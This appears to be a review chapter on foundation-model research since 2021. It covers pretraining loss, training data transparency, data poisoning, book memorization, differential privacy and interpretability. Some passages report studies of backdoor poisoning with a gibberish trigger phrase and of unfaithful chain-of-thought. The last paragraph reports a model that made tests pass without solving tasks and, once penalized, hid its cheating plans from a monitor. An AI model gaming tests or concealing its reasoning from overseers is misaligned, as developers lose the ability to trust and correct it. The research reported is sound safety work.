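The simplest intrinsic measure of a language model is its loss on text it has not seen. Bommasani and colleagues had two objections to relying on it. Models trained on incompatible objectives have losses that no one can meaningfully compare. And loss is only a proxy for the abilities people care about, a relationship that had held in some contexts but would probably break down for more varied ones. (Controlled experiments had also found models with equal losses that adapted differently.)

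In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless proposed loss as a shared measure that developers could use, among others, to agree on limits for new models. As a first step, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's code. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model, according to Aubard in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026). If these are averages per token, as Raschka describes them in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

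Most of the recent improvement in pretraining loss came quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Data on thirteen models from one company are not enough to show whether this was a new trend or a company catching up.

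Released models show that progress in capabilities can speed up well before loss reflects it. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Yet according to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. OpenAI's loss did not show an acceleration until nearly two years later.

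GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure that Anthropic uses, 凤凰网 reported. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a worse score, 137 against 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, one of its four measures of progress, which is consistent with that explanation. WeirdML is a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

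In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a lower loss. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's index from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The release date stands in for everything that changed over time, so the study does not show that reinforcement learning caused all of the improvement at a fixed loss. Ivanov was also unsure whether the 52% figure applies to closed models.

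The chapter's second objection has therefore held up well. Loss is still useful, though. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining. He objected to loss mainly as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

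The first objection, about incompatible objectives, matters less now because most large language models learn to predict the next token. But they still divide text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model can have a higher loss per token without being worse at predicting the text. Ivanov corrected for this and used only text from after the models' training data ended. The results were similar for code and for web pages.

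A company could still deliberately worsen its model's measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagined a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could be extremely capable. They also asked what would happen if a company switched to predicting several tokens at once, which brings back the chapter's original problem.

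### The data hub and its partial substitutes

Losses are also difficult to compare when the training data differ, so *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. The study combined open training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used about one thirty-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, so the ratio between these gains may be different at full scale. But the result supports the chapter's decision to treat data as a separate research problem.

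The data section proposed a data hub that would handle enormous datasets, combine different kinds of data, enforce licenses and privacy rules, and help developers understand the quality of their data. Parts of this now exist, but in separate projects with different aims.

DataComp-LM, which Jeffrey Li and colleagues released in 2024, addresses data quality. It provides 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed training recipes, and participants compete only on which text they select, so a better model is evidence of a better selection. The organizers' best filter was a simple classifier that kept the 10% of documents most similar to a set of instructions, answers and explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 64% on MMLU.

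The Data Provenance Initiative has shown that licensing practice fell far short of the chapter's aims. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. Popular hosting sites gave no license for over 70% of them, and more than half of the licenses they did give were wrong. A 2024 audit found that, within about a year, website owners' new restrictions on crawlers had come to cover at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most important sources. A hub could record these restrictions but could not obtain the owners' permission.

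In 2025, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford launched Marin, an open project that publishes its whole training process, including code, data and failures. Researchers announce each experiment before running it. Marin's first 8-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 benchmarks. Outsiders can rerun Marin's steps to find out whether a choice of data mattered, which they cannot do with a closed model.

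For most commercial models, the public has only summaries of the training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish one. In the official template, large providers are to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A publisher could learn from this list that its site was used, but not which articles were used or how often the model was trained on them.

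The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere began in 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. These averages are hard to compare because the researchers began asking companies to submit information themselves in 2024 and revised the indicators in 2025. Differences between companies in the same year are more informative. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

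A high score means that a company has answered the index's questions, not that its data are lawful, accurate or well chosen. A developer that openly described a badly filtered dataset could outscore one that kept an excellent dataset secret. The index also cannot show which documents led a model to produce a particular answer, because that requires access to the data and a way to trace their effects.

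## Experiments that trace outputs to training data and internal mechanisms

Researchers can learn what a document does to a model by adding it to the training data and seeing what changes. Security researchers run such experiments because attackers could do the same. Much of the training text comes from the open web, so someone could publish documents meant to make a future model misbehave, an attack known as data poisoning.

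Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li (2021), who wrote the chapter's section on security and privacy, compared a foundation model to an operating system. Marcus and Davis used the same comparison to argue about reliability, but Tramèr and colleagues used it because many applications depend on one layer. An attacker who breaks an operating system can reach everything that runs on it, so it is a single point of failure. However, its developer can usually spend far more on security than the developer of any one application, and a good defense protects every application. Tramèr and colleagues called this a security "choke point". Applications would still need some protections of their own, just as they do on a secure operating system.

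### How many documents it takes to poison a model

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis tested models like CLIP and found they could make a model mislabel a chosen image by altering just two of its 3 million training examples.

It was less clear whether larger models are harder to poison. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a language model's training text. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to control more documents.

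Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. They ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

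The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

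This suggests that the single point of failure is easier to attack, but it does not show that the damage would spread to applications. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behavior survives the realistic safety training that a released model goes through. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior. They also tested only a few simple behaviors, in models much smaller than today's largest.

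They do argue that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A developer who finds the documents protects every customer, as the choke-point idea suggests, but finding 250 documents in 260 billion tokens of text is not easy.

### How much of a book a model memorizes

A foundation model can also be a single point of failure for privacy. If it memorizes part of its training data, every application built on it could expose that part.

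Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books they could recover from 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. (Percy Liang was one of the authors.) They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

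$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} p_t$$

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the product is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token. To check that this threshold was strict enough, they ran the test on books published after the models' training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations met it.

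Most models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table uses a stricter threshold of 1% and adds *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. All three models had trained on the dataset that contained both books.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Share of *Sandman Slim* recovered |
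|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Knowing that a book was in the training data is little help in predicting whether a model has memorized it, and an average memorization rate can almost completely hide the differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole dataset, but Cooper and colleagues got it to generate a nearly exact copy of an entire book, *Harry Potter*, from the first few words.

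A low figure also does not prove that a model has memorized little of a book. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that the researchers could recover from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when they used prompts of 800 tokens instead of 50. Because they picked half of the 200 books by hand, partly for their popularity, the results do not show what share of all books a model has memorized.

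For privacy, *Harry Potter* is an extreme case, because many web pages quote it and repetition makes memorization more likely. A private person's medical record would normally appear far less often. Cooper and colleagues also tested models that continue a text, not the chatbots adapted from them. In 2023, however, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, which is evidence that adaptation does not remove memorized text.

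### Private learning on top of public pretraining

The security section also argued that pretraining could help privacy. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on patient records with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Let $M$ be the training procedure, $X$ and $X'$ two datasets that differ by one record, and $Y$ any set of possible outcomes. The procedure is differentially private if

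$$\Pr[M(X) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in Y] + \delta$$

$\delta$ is a very small allowance, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 3$, adding or removing a patient's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 20, apart from that allowance. The training program achieves this by capping each example's influence on each update and adding random noise. The noise makes learning harder, so training from scratch takes a great deal of sensitive data. A model that has already learned English from public text has less to learn from the records.

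Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested this with GPT-2 in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*. The task was to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with sentences written by people. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the pretrained model scored 61.5 after fine-tuning, while the same network trained from scratch scored 15.5. Without privacy protection, the scores were 69.5 and 65.7. Pretraining therefore raised the score by 46 points with privacy protection and by 3.8 without it, which strongly supports the section's argument on this task.

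Li and colleagues also planted made-up records containing random words in the fine-tuning data. When a record appeared ten times, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning memorized it well enough that an attacker could probably have extracted it, while a model trained with private fine-tuning showed almost no sign of having memorized it. The review *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) described public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning as an established approach.

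Florian Tramèr, who had co-written both the report's section and the GPT-2 study, then became a critic of the approach. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) objected mainly that the mathematical guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, though they did not dispute the gains in accuracy. Web text includes personal details that people posted for another purpose, or that someone else posted about them. A model can memorize these details in pretraining and leak them later, even though its developer advertises it as private.

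They also doubted that the usual benchmarks resemble sensitive data. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but every CIFAR-10 category is also in ImageNet. On one medical image test, a large pretrained model without fine-tuning did only slightly better than guessing. Since the best models were too large to run on a phone, people would have to send their private data to a company to use them.

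The point about benchmarks also applies to Li and colleagues' study, because short descriptions of restaurants are common on the web. The worry about phones has weakened as developers have released capable small models. The main objection still stands, but it concerns the pretraining data and does not refute the experiment. Li and colleagues themselves recommended more carefully curated public text for real uses. A hospital could benefit from this approach, as long as it does not promise that the whole model is private.

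### Three levels of understanding

John Hewitt, Armin Thomas and colleagues, who wrote the chapter's interpretability section, drew on the work of the vision scientist David Marr to distinguish three levels of understanding a model: what it does, why it does it, and how. Benchmarks address the first question without looking inside the model. To explain why a model behaves in some way, researchers look for causes in the input or the training data, as in the poisoning experiments. To explain how, they have to find the internal mechanisms.

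The section's example is GPT-3 adding small numbers. After seeing a few sums in the prompt, it usually got the next one right. This might be because of the particular numbers in the prompt, or sums in the training data. But neither explanation would show whether GPT-3 had a general mechanism for addition, or only something that happened to give the right answers.

The larger question is whether a foundation model is better understood as one model or as many. If tasks share mechanisms, researchers can study each mechanism once and apply what they learn widely; otherwise, they have to start again with every task and every adapted version. Hewitt and colleagues suggested testing this by finding the mechanism for addition and checking whether the model also uses it as a step in word problems. They doubted that arithmetic and translation would have much in common.

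### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic carried out much of this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their method came from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They then mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the map describes the replacement rather than the original model, they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original.

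When the model adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once. The first path estimates the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to one for a sum near 92. The second path handles only the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorized table and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

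The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no obvious sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the answer.

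The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it toward answering 9, but other features that activate when a multiplication follows shift the answer to 27. This is close to what Hewitt and colleagues had asked for, and in this case the result favors one model over many. Their guess about translation may also have underestimated sharing in general, since many features in the middle of the network respond to the same meaning in English, French and Chinese.

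Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their maps for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what happens inside the model. The method also does not explain the model's attention patterns, which it takes as given.

### What share of the behavior the methods explain

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied a narrower problem more systematically. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four open models, including two versions of Llama 3. To find out which parts mattered, they replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a different prompt and measured the effect on the answer. The important parts together form a circuit. They then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity and calculated

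$$F = \frac{S_{\text{circuit}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

where each $S$ is a score for how strongly the model favors the right answer. If the score were 1 for the full model, 0.5 with every part averaged out and 0.98 with only the circuit intact, $F$ would be 0.96. (The individual scores are invented, but 0.96 is the actual average result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.)

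About 1.5% of the neurons in the middle and later layers were enough to get the answers right. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important ones to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, several such rules each add a little support for 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

In both studies, the models did not add the way children learn to in school, but they did more than look up whole sums. The evidence on sharing from Nikankin and colleagues is more mixed. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations mattered only for that operation, so the operations are partly separate even within arithmetic.

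The 96% and the quarter measure different things. The 96% is a share of performance on short sums that the model already got right, and it measures how well the researchers located the relevant parts, not how fully they understood them. The quarter is the approximate share of varied prompts on which the researchers learned something useful. Nobody has a comparable figure for everything a large model does.

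### What fine-tuning does to existing mechanisms

Another question in the interpretability section was whether adapted versions of one model share mechanisms. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with versions fine-tuned on conversations or arithmetic. The models read which object was in which box and then had to name the contents of one box. Every version used largely the same circuit to do this. Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved performance on the task, mainly by making that circuit better at tracking positions.

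Xu Wang and colleagues studied mathematical tasks that the base model was bad at, where fine-tuning has more to change. In 2025 they reported that most of the circuit's components stayed the same but the connections between them changed considerably. These studies make it plausible that adapted models inherit flaws, as the report's introduction claimed. How much they inherit probably depends on how much the new task differs from what the model could already do.

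Most of this work examines a model's activity on particular inputs, but one of the newest approaches divides up the model's parameters. Earlier versions worked on small models, such as a transformer trained on a toy task, and *interpreting lm parameters*, from the company Goodfire, extended the approach to full language models. Because a model uses the same parameters for every task, this could become a more direct way to see what tasks share.

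### Whether models can explain themselves

Hewitt and colleagues were skeptical of asking a model how it works, even though this would be much easier. They reasoned that language models are very good at writing plausible text with no basis in fact, so a model's explanation of itself might be unfounded too.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition fits that worry. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described the way people add, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But their map for that prompt showed the same two parallel paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

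Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so the written steps could help produce the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which is evidence that it had used the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. However, the models could use the hints without writing about them, and harder problems may require models to write out more of their reasoning.

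Reasoning models still seem to be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, and found their reasoning substantially more faithful than that of ordinary models, though it used only one type of hint and one exam. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models are generally more faithful, though not entirely faithful.

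Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model that read its reasoning could catch it. When the researchers penalized the first model for revealing these plans in its reasoning, it eventually learned to hide them and kept cheating. A developer who read only that reasoning could easily have concluded that the cheating had stopped. The researchers recommended against applying strong training pressure to written reasoning.
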